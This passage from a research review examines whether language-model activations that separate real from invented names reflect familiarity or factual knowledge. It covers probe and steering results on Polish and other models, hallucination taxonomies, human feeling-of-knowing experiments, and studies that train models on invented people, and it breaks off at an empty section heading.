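Brzezinka controlled one of these differences by matching the number of tokens in real and invented names. His 1,440 entities are Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In each category, he sorted 300 real entities into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia and added 60 invented names. He searched for the invented names to check that nobody had them, then selected them so that token count alone hardly distinguished them from real ones, with a pooled AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 across the four model families he tested.

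He asked each of the twelve models who or what each entity is, and recorded the model's activations at the last token of the question. He then trained a probe on these activations to separate invented names from the most-viewed 30% of real ones. The training labels contained no finer information about popularity, so any further ranking of real names has to come from the activations.

The probe's scores followed popularity in the Polish-adapted models, but hardly at all in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The table shows the largest model in each family. Its last column gives the AUROC for separating real names from invented ones, using names the probe had not seen in training.

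| Detector | Correlation with page views | Real versus invented |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.859 |
| Spelling alone | not reported | 0.786 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference in correlations. In Qwen3, the correlation was 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 at 14 billion, while the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion, reached 0.35. Two PLLuM models provide better evidence, because their developers made them by training existing models further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM version. Exposure to Polish text probably caused the increase, since the names were the same before and after and their spelling therefore can't account for it.

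### Separating names without ranking them

Gemma 4 and Qwen3 separate real from invented names well but barely rank the real ones by popularity, possibly because their probes rely heavily on what the names look like. Brzezinka matched token counts, but not letter patterns or how common the parts of each name are, and a classifier that used only letter sequences reached 0.786. A probe that picked up how natural a Polish name looks would not be expected to score famous people higher than obscure ones. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 also beat the letter-sequence classifier by the smallest margins, 0.085 and 0.073, compared with 0.148 for Bielik and 0.117 for PLLuM. With only four models, that pattern could be a coincidence.

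Another possibility is that Polish page views are a poor measure of what these two models were trained on. A writer whom many Poles look up may hardly appear in training text that is mostly in other languages. The models could then have a graded signal of familiarity that doesn't follow popularity in Poland.

Qwen3's answers give some support to this second explanation. Brzezinka took five answers from each model about each of 240 real entities and had another language model judge them. Qwen3 14B gave mostly correct answers about only seven of the 240. Its probe score ranked those seven above most of the others, with an AUROC of 0.914 and a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.99. The score also helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and domain, so it seems to contain some information about exposure or knowledge that is not reflected in page views.

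The same result shows that separating real names from invented ones is weak evidence that a model knows about the real ones. A model that was mostly wrong about 233 of 240 real entities still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.859. It is very unlikely to have done so by detecting which names it had facts about. Brzezinka similarly argues that recognising that somebody exists doesn't require knowing anything useful about them.

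Both explanations may be partly right. Names of real people who became known only after training could help distinguish the two, because they look natural but the model has had no exposure to them. A probe would score these names high if it relies on spelling and low if it relies on exposure. Brzezinka suggests using real entities from after the cutoff as a follow-up test.

### Changing the language of the question

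A probe might also respond to the wording around the name. To test this, Brzezinka used an earlier set of Polish entities with six models from the Bielik and Gemma 4 families. He replaced the Polish question "Kim jest …?" with "Who is …?" and left each name unchanged. Probes trained on questions in one language kept 96% to 101% of their usual AUROC when tested on questions in the other.

The probes in that test had seen the same names in the other language during training. When Brzezinka tested them on new names, the four Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, but the two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%. Some of Gemma 4's apparent robustness therefore came from reusing the same names in the test.

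Since the name stays the same, the experiment can rule out the rest of the question as the main cue, but not the spelling of the name. It also helps explain Gemma 4's low correlation with popularity. If trouble with Polish were the cause, asking the questions in English should have strengthened the model's signal. The signal weakened slightly instead, so the more likely cause is how familiar the model is with the entities.

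### Familiarity and the decision to abstain

A model can have a signal of familiarity and never act on it. The activations of Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 separated real entities from invented ones, yet each model gave 1,600 answers about them without refusing once. Of the four models in the table, only Gemma 4 12B ever refused to answer.

Gemma 4 refused to answer 62% of the time when asked about invented entities and 44% of the time when asked about real ones. The type of entity made a larger difference. The model refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about people, in addition to any signal of knowledge. A refusal rate therefore doesn't directly measure familiarity or ignorance.

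He then steered Gemma 4 12B, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. He computed a single familiarity direction by subtracting the average activations for the obscure and invented names from those for the famous ones. Pushing the model towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards familiarity lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal, but they often made the output nonsensical.

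The effects are large, even though the pushes were smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. By Brzezinka's formula, the strongest push in these results was about 39% of the length of the activation vector, compared with about twice the vector's length in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. But the experiment covers one model and one domain, and he built and tested the direction on the same names. He also applied it at every position while the model was generating text. As he acknowledges, the results show that the direction can control refusals, not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse.

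### Testing the latents at natural values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two latents from Ferrando and colleagues on 800 entities that had not been used to choose them. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with an AUROC of 0.745. The original finding therefore held up, although the separation was far from perfect.

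Che and Li also reproduced the steering effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention in Gemma 2 2B from 33% to 79%. They had a language model classify the responses, after checking its labels against those of two people. Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, which would have put the rate for the same steered responses at 92%.

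Without steering, the unknown-entity latent had a median of 4.8 on their questions and never exceeded 31.7. Steering raised it to about 118. They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name and asked 400 new questions about unknown entities.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
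| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value added only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), while the high value added 12. The original form of steering added 46 points, but it also changes all the tokens after the name. The natural-value and high-value edits differ only in size, so comparing them is fair. As a control, Che and Li set a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to a natural value. This raised refusals by 29 points, so their method can detect an effect at natural values.

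Anthropic's researchers had noticed something similar in Claude. They needed interventions that were large relative to the features' usual activity to get interesting effects. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

### Swapping values between questions

A latent's natural values might still matter if they differed in the right way between known and unknown names. To test this, Che and Li made 148 pairs, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity of the same type. Gemma abstained on 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, a difference of 41. The researchers copied the latent's value from each unknown-entity question into its partner and measured how much of the difference this reproduced:

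share transferred = (change in abstentions on known-entity questions) / 41.

There were five more abstentions with the unknown-entity latent, which is 5/41 of the difference, or 0.12 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.34). There were two more with the known-entity latent, or 0.05 of the difference (95% interval −0.15 to 0.24). The true effects could be zero or modest, but neither latent is likely to account for even half of the difference.

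Che and Li also copied values the other way, from known-entity questions into unknown-entity ones, to see how much of the difference disappeared. They repeated both tests with "dense directions", each the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. These don't depend on a sparse autoencoder having isolated the right latent.

| Signal | Share transferred | Share removed |
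|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The dense directions had much larger effects than the latents, but Llama and Gemma showed opposite patterns. In Llama, inserting the value from an unknown name into a question about a known one nearly reproduced the usual rate of abstention. Replacing the value for an unknown name, however, hardly increased how often Llama answered, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information. In Gemma, replacing the value removed most of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names, but inserting it reproduced only about a quarter of that difference. Abstention in Gemma seems to depend on this direction together with something else.

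Low scores in these tests don't prove that a model never uses a signal, because each edit changes one layer at one token. In Che and Li's control for refusing instructions, setting the refusal direction to zero in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues also found a much larger effect when they removed the unknown-entity direction from the whole model than Che and Li did at one token. These two results are compatible if the unknown-entity direction matters in many places, or if removing it everywhere also disrupts other processes.

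The audit therefore weakens the claim that these two latents are the mechanism behind Gemma's abstentions, but not the broader claim that activations separate known from unknown names. The result for Llama suggests that such a difference can cause abstention at natural values. But Che and Li used the original labels to sort known from unknown entities. The two questions in a pair usually differ both in how familiar the name is and in how many facts the model has about it, so a transfer of 0.89 can't show which of these made Llama abstain.

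## Comparisons that separate recognising a name from knowing the facts

To find out whether a signal tracks familiarity or knowledge, researchers have to vary one and hold the other constant. Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked how people can tell that they know an answer before remembering it.

### A false feeling of knowing in people

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some so often that participants learned the answers. Each time a problem appeared, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it, a limit meant to make them choose before they could recall the answer. They then had 1.4 seconds to start giving a retrieved answer or 20 seconds to calculate one, and correct retrievals earned far more. Their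 choices were quite accurate.

Accuracy alone can't show what people based their choices on, because someone who has often seen 23 × 27 is familiar with the numbers and has also practised the answer. Reder and Ritter therefore varied how often people saw complete problems separately from how often they saw the parts. Exposure to the parts predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did. Reder and Ritter also swapped the operator in some practised problems, changing multiplication to addition or the reverse. Participants had not learned the answers to these new problems, but they were as likely to think they knew them as they were for the original problems.

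A swapped problem combines a familiar question with an unknown answer, and most test sets for language models leave out this combination. If Reder and Ritter had used only practised problems and entirely new ones, they could not have distinguished a feeling based on familiarity from one based on knowing the answers.

Another possible explanation was that people mistook a swapped problem for the original and began to recall the original's answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues tested this in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997) with problems that 25 participants saw often but seldom answered. On five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen whether to retrieve or calculate, so the problem became more familiar while its answer got little practice. They found that people's choices followed familiarity with the problem, not whether they could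 retrieve some answer, right or wrong.

Familiarity is still a useful cue in ordinary conditions. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (*Knowing we know before we know*, 2009) repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from participants' scalps. The more often a problem had appeared, the more often people chose to retrieve its answer and the more often they retrieved it correctly. The recordings differed between successful retrievals and calculations as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, well before anyone gave an answer.

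Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued instead that people have to search their memory to judge whether it holds an answer, because they have no internal monitor that detects this directly. On his account, their feeling of knowing grows with how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, people tried to recall nonsense strings of letters. The more letters they recalled, even wrong ones, the surer they felt that they would recognise the full string. The feeling usually predicts memory fairly well because most of what comes to mind is right.

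The feeling of knowing an answer can mislead when a question brings the wrong things to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe asking Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Even people who gave no answer tended to feel too strongly that they knew it.

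Koriat and Levy-Sadot then tested both accounts by varying the familiarity of general-knowledge questions independently of how much information they brought to mind. Familiarity and the amount of information both increased the feeling of knowing, but the amount mattered mostly when the question was familiar. They proposed that familiarity acts early and prompts a search of memory, and that the results of the search then add to the feeling. Neither mechanism checks directly for the correct answer, so a signal can predict knowledge well on ordinary questions without such a check. The same could be true of a probe on a language model.

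### Famous, obscure and invented names

In the July 2026 study of Bielik, Brzezinka's groups of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Besides training probes, he tried two measures that don't need training labels. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one layer, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ².

The two measures are then

concentration = Σ pᵢ² and entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

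Brzezinka thought that recalling facts might concentrate activity in a few neurons and that making them up might spread it across many. He measured concentration, which is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/N if N neurons share it equally, and entropy, which is 0 in the first case and log N in the second. He took both measures at the last token of the question and reported the better one at its best layer.

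Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates a score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random and repeated the procedure many times, one shuffle in twenty gave an AUROC above roughly 0.70 to 0.74, so a score has to beat that range rather than 0.5. The table shows the results for athletes and the number of famous athletes about whom each model gave five correct answers out of five.

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Fully correct, strict | Fully correct, lenient |
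|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Across all four domains, famous names separated from invented ones at 0.95 to 1.00 and from obscure ones at 0.96 to 1.00.

The obscure group makes this test better than one with only famous and invented names. Obscure athletes have real Polish names with ordinary spelling, so the oddness of invented names can't explain why a model's activations distinguish obscure athletes from famous ones. Familiarity could still explain the difference, as in Galeone and colleagues' test of common and obscure entities, because famous athletes appear in far more text and the models also know more about them.

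Comparing obscure names with invented ones gives a rough idea of how much spelling contributes. The smallest model's score of 0.699 is within the range that shuffled labels can produce. The 7B and 11B models score higher, so their activations differ somewhat between the two groups. This difference could come from spelling or from slight exposure to the obscure athletes, and Brzezinka treats it as an upper limit on the effect of spelling and plausibility.

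The number of fully correct answers rose steeply with model size, from 0 to 19 of 42 under strict grading, while recognition was close to its maximum in every model. These scores can't show whether recognition also improves with size, because separating famous athletes from invented ones is so easy that even the smallest model did it almost perfectly.

The strict counts somewhat understate what the models knew. The grader marked some answers wrong because a length limit had cut them off, and counted its own unreadable verdicts as "incorrect". The small models also tended to identify an athlete correctly and then add false achievements, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The 1.5B model therefore knew some facts about many of the athletes, and its activations might reflect that knowledge as well as familiarity, but they can't reflect whether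 every detail in its answer will be right.

Brzezinka repeated the test on two Gemma 4 models, which aren't specialised in Polish. Probes separated famous from obscure names at 0.94 on average in both, although under strict grading one model was fully correct about only three of the 42 famous athletes and the other about seven. The larger model refused all five times for seven of the famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. It refused at least as readily for obscure athletes as for invented ones, which suggests that it wasn't refusing because a person didn't exist. Of the 2,520 answers that the four Bielik models gave about athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

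The wording of the question also affected the probes' scores. Probes trained in one domain and tested in another averaged 0.92 to 0.99, but one trained on cities scored only 0.637 on athletes. Brzezinka had asked "What is X?" about cities and "Who is X?" about people. When he used "What do you know about X?" for both cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model. Probes trained on cities still scored lower on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98. Changing the template can therefore change a detector's score substantially without changing what the model knows.

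### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

To hold familiarity roughly constant, Brzezinka looked only at the 42 famous athletes and tried to separate those a model described correctly from those it got wrong. A signal that only distinguishes famous people from everyone else should help little here. The table uses the lenient grading. Its last column is the probe's score after a single random shuffle of the labels, a rough and probably too generous threshold.

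| Bielik model | Right / wrong | Trained probe | Better activity measure | Probe, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6 / 36 | 0.681 | 0.829 | 0.806 |
| 4.5B | 16 / 26 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.675 |
| 7B | 24 / 18 | 0.706 | 0.748 | 0.819 |
| 11B | 33 / 9 | 0.929 | 0.681 | 0.744 |

The results are inconsistent across models. The probe did well in the largest model, but in two others it did worse than it did with shuffled labels. In the 11B model, the activity measure did best in a layer so close to the input that Brzezinka considers the score noise. He also tried looser definitions of a correct athlete, but the pattern was no clearer. The probe's 0.929 comes from a small set of athletes with only nine wrong cases, and he calls it suggestive.

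The test didn't find a consistent signal of reliability, but the models may still have one. The question may have been poorly suited to finding it, because "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" doesn't ask for any particular fact and Brzezinka recorded the activations before the model began to answer. If what led the model to claim a false title arose only while it was answering, the earlier activations could hardly have shown that it would be wrong.

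Brzezinka presents semantic entropy as succeeding where the activation measures failed. This established method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, so a model that gives the same answer five times scores zero. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models.

But that test covered all 126 athletes, not just the famous ones. In the 11B model, 19 famous athletes counted as correct. If all the obscure and invented athletes counted as wrong, which the published counts suggest, then 23 famous athletes and 84 others made up the wrong group. A detector that only recognised fame would rank the 84 correctly and tie on the 23:

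AUROC = (84 + ½ × 23) / 107 ≈ 0.89.

Semantic entropy scored 0.87. The same calculation for name recognition alone gives 0.86 for the 7B model, where semantic entropy scored 0.83, and 0.84 for the 4.5B model, where it scored 0.78. Recognising famous names could therefore have scored slightly higher than semantic entropy on all three models. Semantic entropy may still measure something else, but showing this would require a test restricted to famous athletes.

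### Errors that draw on learned associations

Cheang and colleagues classified errors by how they arise instead of by how famous the subject is. Associated hallucinations come from a strong association the model has learned, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago, which can lead it to answer wrongly that he was born there. Unassociated hallucinations have little to do with the subject's name, as when a model that has learned nothing relevant about Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland.

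They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again but blocked its attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it. They then compared the probabilities P that the model had given to possible next tokens with the new probabilities Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q).

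The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and grows as they differ more. Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, and all other errors as unassociated. For Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The researchers then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They also tested two simpler signals: the probability of the answer's tokens and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

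| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

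Every method detected unassociated hallucinations well and associated ones poorly. Page views alone scored 0.87 on Llama's unassociated hallucinations, not far below the best probe, so a detector can achieve much of that success without any information from inside the model. On associated hallucinations, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing. The best probes still scored 0.63 to 0.69, so the activations may contain a weak signal that an answer is wrong.

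Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. This resembles Koriat's account of people, in which incorrect information that comes to mind strengthens the feeling of knowing just as correct information does.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of error follows from how the researchers sorted them. They put an error in the associated group only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did. A detector that treats strong dependence as a sign of correctness could therefore hardly rate these errors as less likely to be correct than the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting partly determines their results for attention. The results for page views are more informative because the sorting did not use popularity.

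Associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects, making up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular group and 14% about the most popular. But even for the most popular group, unassociated hallucinations made up 34% of answers. About 70% of the errors about that group were therefore of the kind that detectors catch more easily, although this share depends on the threshold the researchers used to sort the errors.

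The researchers also tried to train Llama to refuse when it would otherwise hallucinate. After training on unassociated hallucinations and correct answers, it refused on 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated ones. It refused about as often, 29.5%, on questions it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When it was trained on associated hallucinations instead, it still refused on only 33% of new associated cases.

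### Errors on questions that a model can answer

A model can produce an associated hallucination whether or not it has the fact. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have stored "Honolulu" but failed to produce it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate errors that models make despite having the fact from errors that they make without it.

One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, it collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. It counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. It set aside the cases in between, which never exceeded 6% of the questions. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the facts were known to the models and about 30% were unknown. On Natural Questions, about a third were known and 60%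 to 64% were unknown.

The researchers then asked the known questions again, with new instructions and one worked example instead of three. Some instructions told the model to be accurate, some were written in a hesitant voice, and one set contained spelling mistakes. The models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it answered the Arctic fox.

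The question, its names and the model's stored knowledge were the same both times, so neither an unfamiliar name nor a missing fact can explain why the answer changed. Different models also tended to make these errors on different questions, even when both knew the answers. When two models were compared, both made such an error on only 9% to 16% of the questions where at least one did.

To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering. They reasoned that steering adds no new facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the right answer. They averaged the activations for correct answers (F) and for errors (H) in 48 attention heads, then moved the activations E of a new example towards the correct ones:

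E′ = E + α(F − H).

Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The difference appeared in all three models and with all four types of prompt.

This supports the labels for the groups as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the "unknown" facts were missing. Every error in the known group was on a question that the model had answered correctly six times out of six under another prompt, so steering only had to undo the effect of the new instructions. Even so, it failed to correct most of those errors, and it would probably also fail on a fact that the model had stored but could seldom recall. The "unknown" label is based on six answers to one form of the question. Calderon and colleagues recovered many facts by letting models reason, and Kim and colleagues did so by rewording the question.

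### One entity under two names

Che and Li changed the name in a question and kept the entity the same, whereas Simhi and colleagues changed the instructions around the question. For example, Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about one video game under two names, with the questions "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Across 500 such pairs, using the common name instead of a rare alias raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 7.6 to 14.8).

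The two questions in a pair ask for the same fact about the same thing. Even when the model had stored the fact, it sometimes failed to produce it just because the name was less familiar. Novelty in a question can therefore prevent a model from retrieving a fact it has stored, and it can also occur when the model has not stored the fact.

Some of the gain may come from clues in the common names. "Battlefield" suggests a war game, while "BFP4F" offers little hint of one, so the model might have guessed a genre it hadn't stored. Common names of films and songs may offer similar clues. An estimate of how often an unfamiliar name prevents recall would have to exclude pairs in which one name hints at the answer.

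Che and Li next looked for the part of the model's internal state responsible for the benefit of using the common name. They ran each question with the rare alias but, at a single layer, replaced the activations at the last token of the name with those from the same question with the common name.

| Change to the question with the rare alias | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name | +11.2 points | 7.6 to 14.8 |
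| Copy the full internal state at that point | +10.6 points | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy only the known-entity latent | −0.2 points | −2.0 to 1.6 |

Copying the full state recovered almost the whole gain. That state contains all the information the model has computed about the name by that layer, including any clues in the name's wording, so the result locates the useful information without identifying it. Copying only the known-entity latent, the feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, recovered none of the gain, and the top of the interval for that estimate is about a seventh of the effect of using the common name.

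The latent was also higher for common names than for aliases of the same entities, so it varies with the name even when the entity, and whatever the model has stored about it, stays the same. This is what we would expect from a familiarity signal. But the common names also made some of the facts easier for the model to retrieve, so the latent could reflect access to facts rather than the name. Pairs in which the model answers correctly under both names would help decide between these explanations. If the latent were still higher for the common name in those pairs, the difference couldn't be due to whether the model could produce the answer.

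## Models trained on a chosen set of facts

Researchers who test a model on real names can seldom check what it saw in training. They can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model on only some of them.

### One person with one missing fact

Suppose a researcher invents a person named Ilse Farrowby and writes many short biographies of her. They all give her birth year, employer and subject of study, but never her birthplace. The training text also covers hundreds of other invented people, omitting one of these four attributes at random for each person, and it never includes the name Tobin Marsk.

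| Question | Name in training text | Answer in training text |
|---|---|---|
| When was Ilse Farrowby born? | Yes | Yes |
| Who employs Ilse Farrowby? | Yes | Yes |
| What did Ilse Farrowby study? | Yes | Yes |
| Where was Ilse Farrowby born? | Yes | No |
| Where was Tobin Marsk born? | No | No |

All four questions about Farrowby use the same name, so a detector that responds only to familiarity gives them the same score. Across many such people, its AUROC is 0.5. A question-only baseline should also have an AUROC of about 0.5 on people outside its own training set, because the biographies omit each attribute equally often.

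Adding people like Marsk brings the original problem back. Suppose the test includes one unmentioned person for every taught one, with the same four questions about each. Of every five questions without an answer in the training text, four then have an unfamiliar name. Familiarity alone ranks those four correctly and ties on the fifth:

AUROC = (4 + ½) / 5 = 0.90.

The withheld fact also has to be hard to guess. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a benchmark for removing information from models, includes 500 invented people whose email addresses all follow the pattern firstname_lastname@me.com. A model could produce one of these addresses without having seen it. Their phone numbers are ten random digits, so they would be much better facts to withhold.

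No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this design, in which a model learns about a person but never sees one chosen attribute. The closest studies withhold everything about some people or have a different purpose. For example, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) teaches a model some invented facts and withholds others, but to study how later training on new facts causes errors about old ones.

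Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, controlled exposure to single facts. They continued training three models on 50 pairs of fictional people and varied how unevenly the text linked a fact to the two people in a pair. As exposure became more uneven, the models' later choices between the two shifted in the same direction. In Ministral 3, the measure of this preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564. Exposure to one fact can therefore affect answers by itself, but the models only had to choose between two people, so the study didn't test whether they could recognise that a fact was missing.

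### Confident answers about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, typically 64,000. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. The researchers then tested the models on 16,000 people absent from the training text.

A model with no information about a person should spread its prediction over the possible values according to how common they are. Its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, would then equal the entropy of those values:

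L₀ = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

With ten equally common universities, L₀ is log 10, or about 2.3. Suppose a model instead gives 91% to one university, chosen without any knowledge of the person, and 1% to each of the others. Its expected loss is

−0.1 log 0.91 − 0.9 log 0.01 ≈ 4.2.

A loss above L₀ on unseen people therefore indicates misplaced confidence. Zucchet and colleagues found that this confidence appeared as soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training text. These models had received no chat training, which in Gemma seems to be what connects a signal for unknown names to declining to answer.

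The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training text, so their probabilities gave some warning of what they didn't know. But the models had both seen the names of the people in the training text and learned facts about them, and either could have raised their confidence. Withholding Farrowby's birthplace from the training text would help separate these two explanations. If the model were as confident about her birthplace as about her employer, its confidence would depend on whether it had seen her name. If it were only as confident as it is about Marsk's birthplace, its confidence would depend on whether it had learned the fact.

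Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, also left some people out of the training text entirely. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on 155,844 questions and answers about invented people. He then trained a small network on the model's activations at the end of each question to predict whether the question concerned people from the training text, people left out of it, or both.

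Recognising the names should have been enough for this task, but the main version was right on only 68% of 2,000 test questions. On open questions, which ask for a fact rather than whether a stated fact is true, it was right 47% of the time, while always choosing the same one of the two larger groups would have scored 39%. Yet the model had correctly answered all 119 open questions in a sample of its training data. A model can evidently recall facts even when past exposure is hard to read from its activations, at least for this network and at that point in the question.

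The network did much better on yes-or-no questions, at 81%. Those questions include a claimed fact as well as a name, which may have helped. Suslov's text-only baseline predicted whether answers were reliable, not whether the people had been in the training text, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

### Recalling every diary entry and no more

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for a missing fact about a familiar person. They generated diaries for between 1,000 and 64,000 invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. An entry had a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1" and up to eight details, such as the time of day. The models had to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer was correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly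 and added no others.

None of these documents gives the total number of entries. If Tom wrote three, the model has to stop after the third, even though his name is familiar and a fourth entry would look natural. The training data included every diary and the full answers for 90% of the diarists, which taught the models the task. The test used diarists whose full answers the models had not seen.

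Small models tended to recall a seemingly random number of entries. Since all eight lengths were equally common, a model that remembered every entry but stopped at random would be right 12.5% of the time. With 32,000 diarists, the smallest Flan-T5 model scored 13.1%, while an OPT model with 125 million parameters scored 91.9%. When all of a person's entries were in one training document, every Flan-T5 model scored almost perfectly. Flan-T5 therefore had trouble combining separate documents, not memorising that much text.

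Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a topic. But someone with eight entries appears in eight times as many diary documents as someone with one, so a model could estimate the number of entries from how familiar the name is. It would have to detect small differences in familiarity to be right 92% of the time, so I doubt this is the whole explanation, but the design can't rule it out. Repeating some people's entries in the training text would break the link between familiarity and the number of entries.

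The models had also been trained, using thousands of other diarists, to stop at the right place. Their success is evidence that a model can learn to detect where its information ends, but it is weaker evidence about whether models do this without such training.

### Familiar names without their articles

*It's All Training* (2026) offers more natural evidence. It describes a model with 13 billion parameters, about one billion of them active at a time, trained only on text generated from roughly 58,000 chosen Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked the model about 500 subjects of those articles and 600 subjects whose articles they had left out, matching the two groups on page views and type of subject.

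About half of the left-out names still appeared in the training text, because articles often mention other subjects. The middle figure below is derived from the published totals.

| Subject | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Article used for training | 20% |
| Article left out, name occurs in training text | 59% |
| Article left out, name never occurs | 74% |

The model abstained 15 points less often when a name occurred in the training text, even though it had not learned from the subject's article. Familiarity with the name would explain this. The paper treats these mentions as containing no facts, but some probably did. When the model attempted an answer, 55% of its checkable claims were correct for names that never occurred, compared with 62% for all the left-out subjects. Some name matches were also meaningless, because titles such as "The 1" are common strings.

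The larger drop, from 59% to 20%, is just as hard to interpret. The model had learned far more about subjects whose articles it was trained on, but it had also seen their names much more often, because the researchers generated about 100 training examples from each passage. It had also been taught when not to answer directly, because a fifth of the questions in its main training task called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

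### Removing recognition from a trained model

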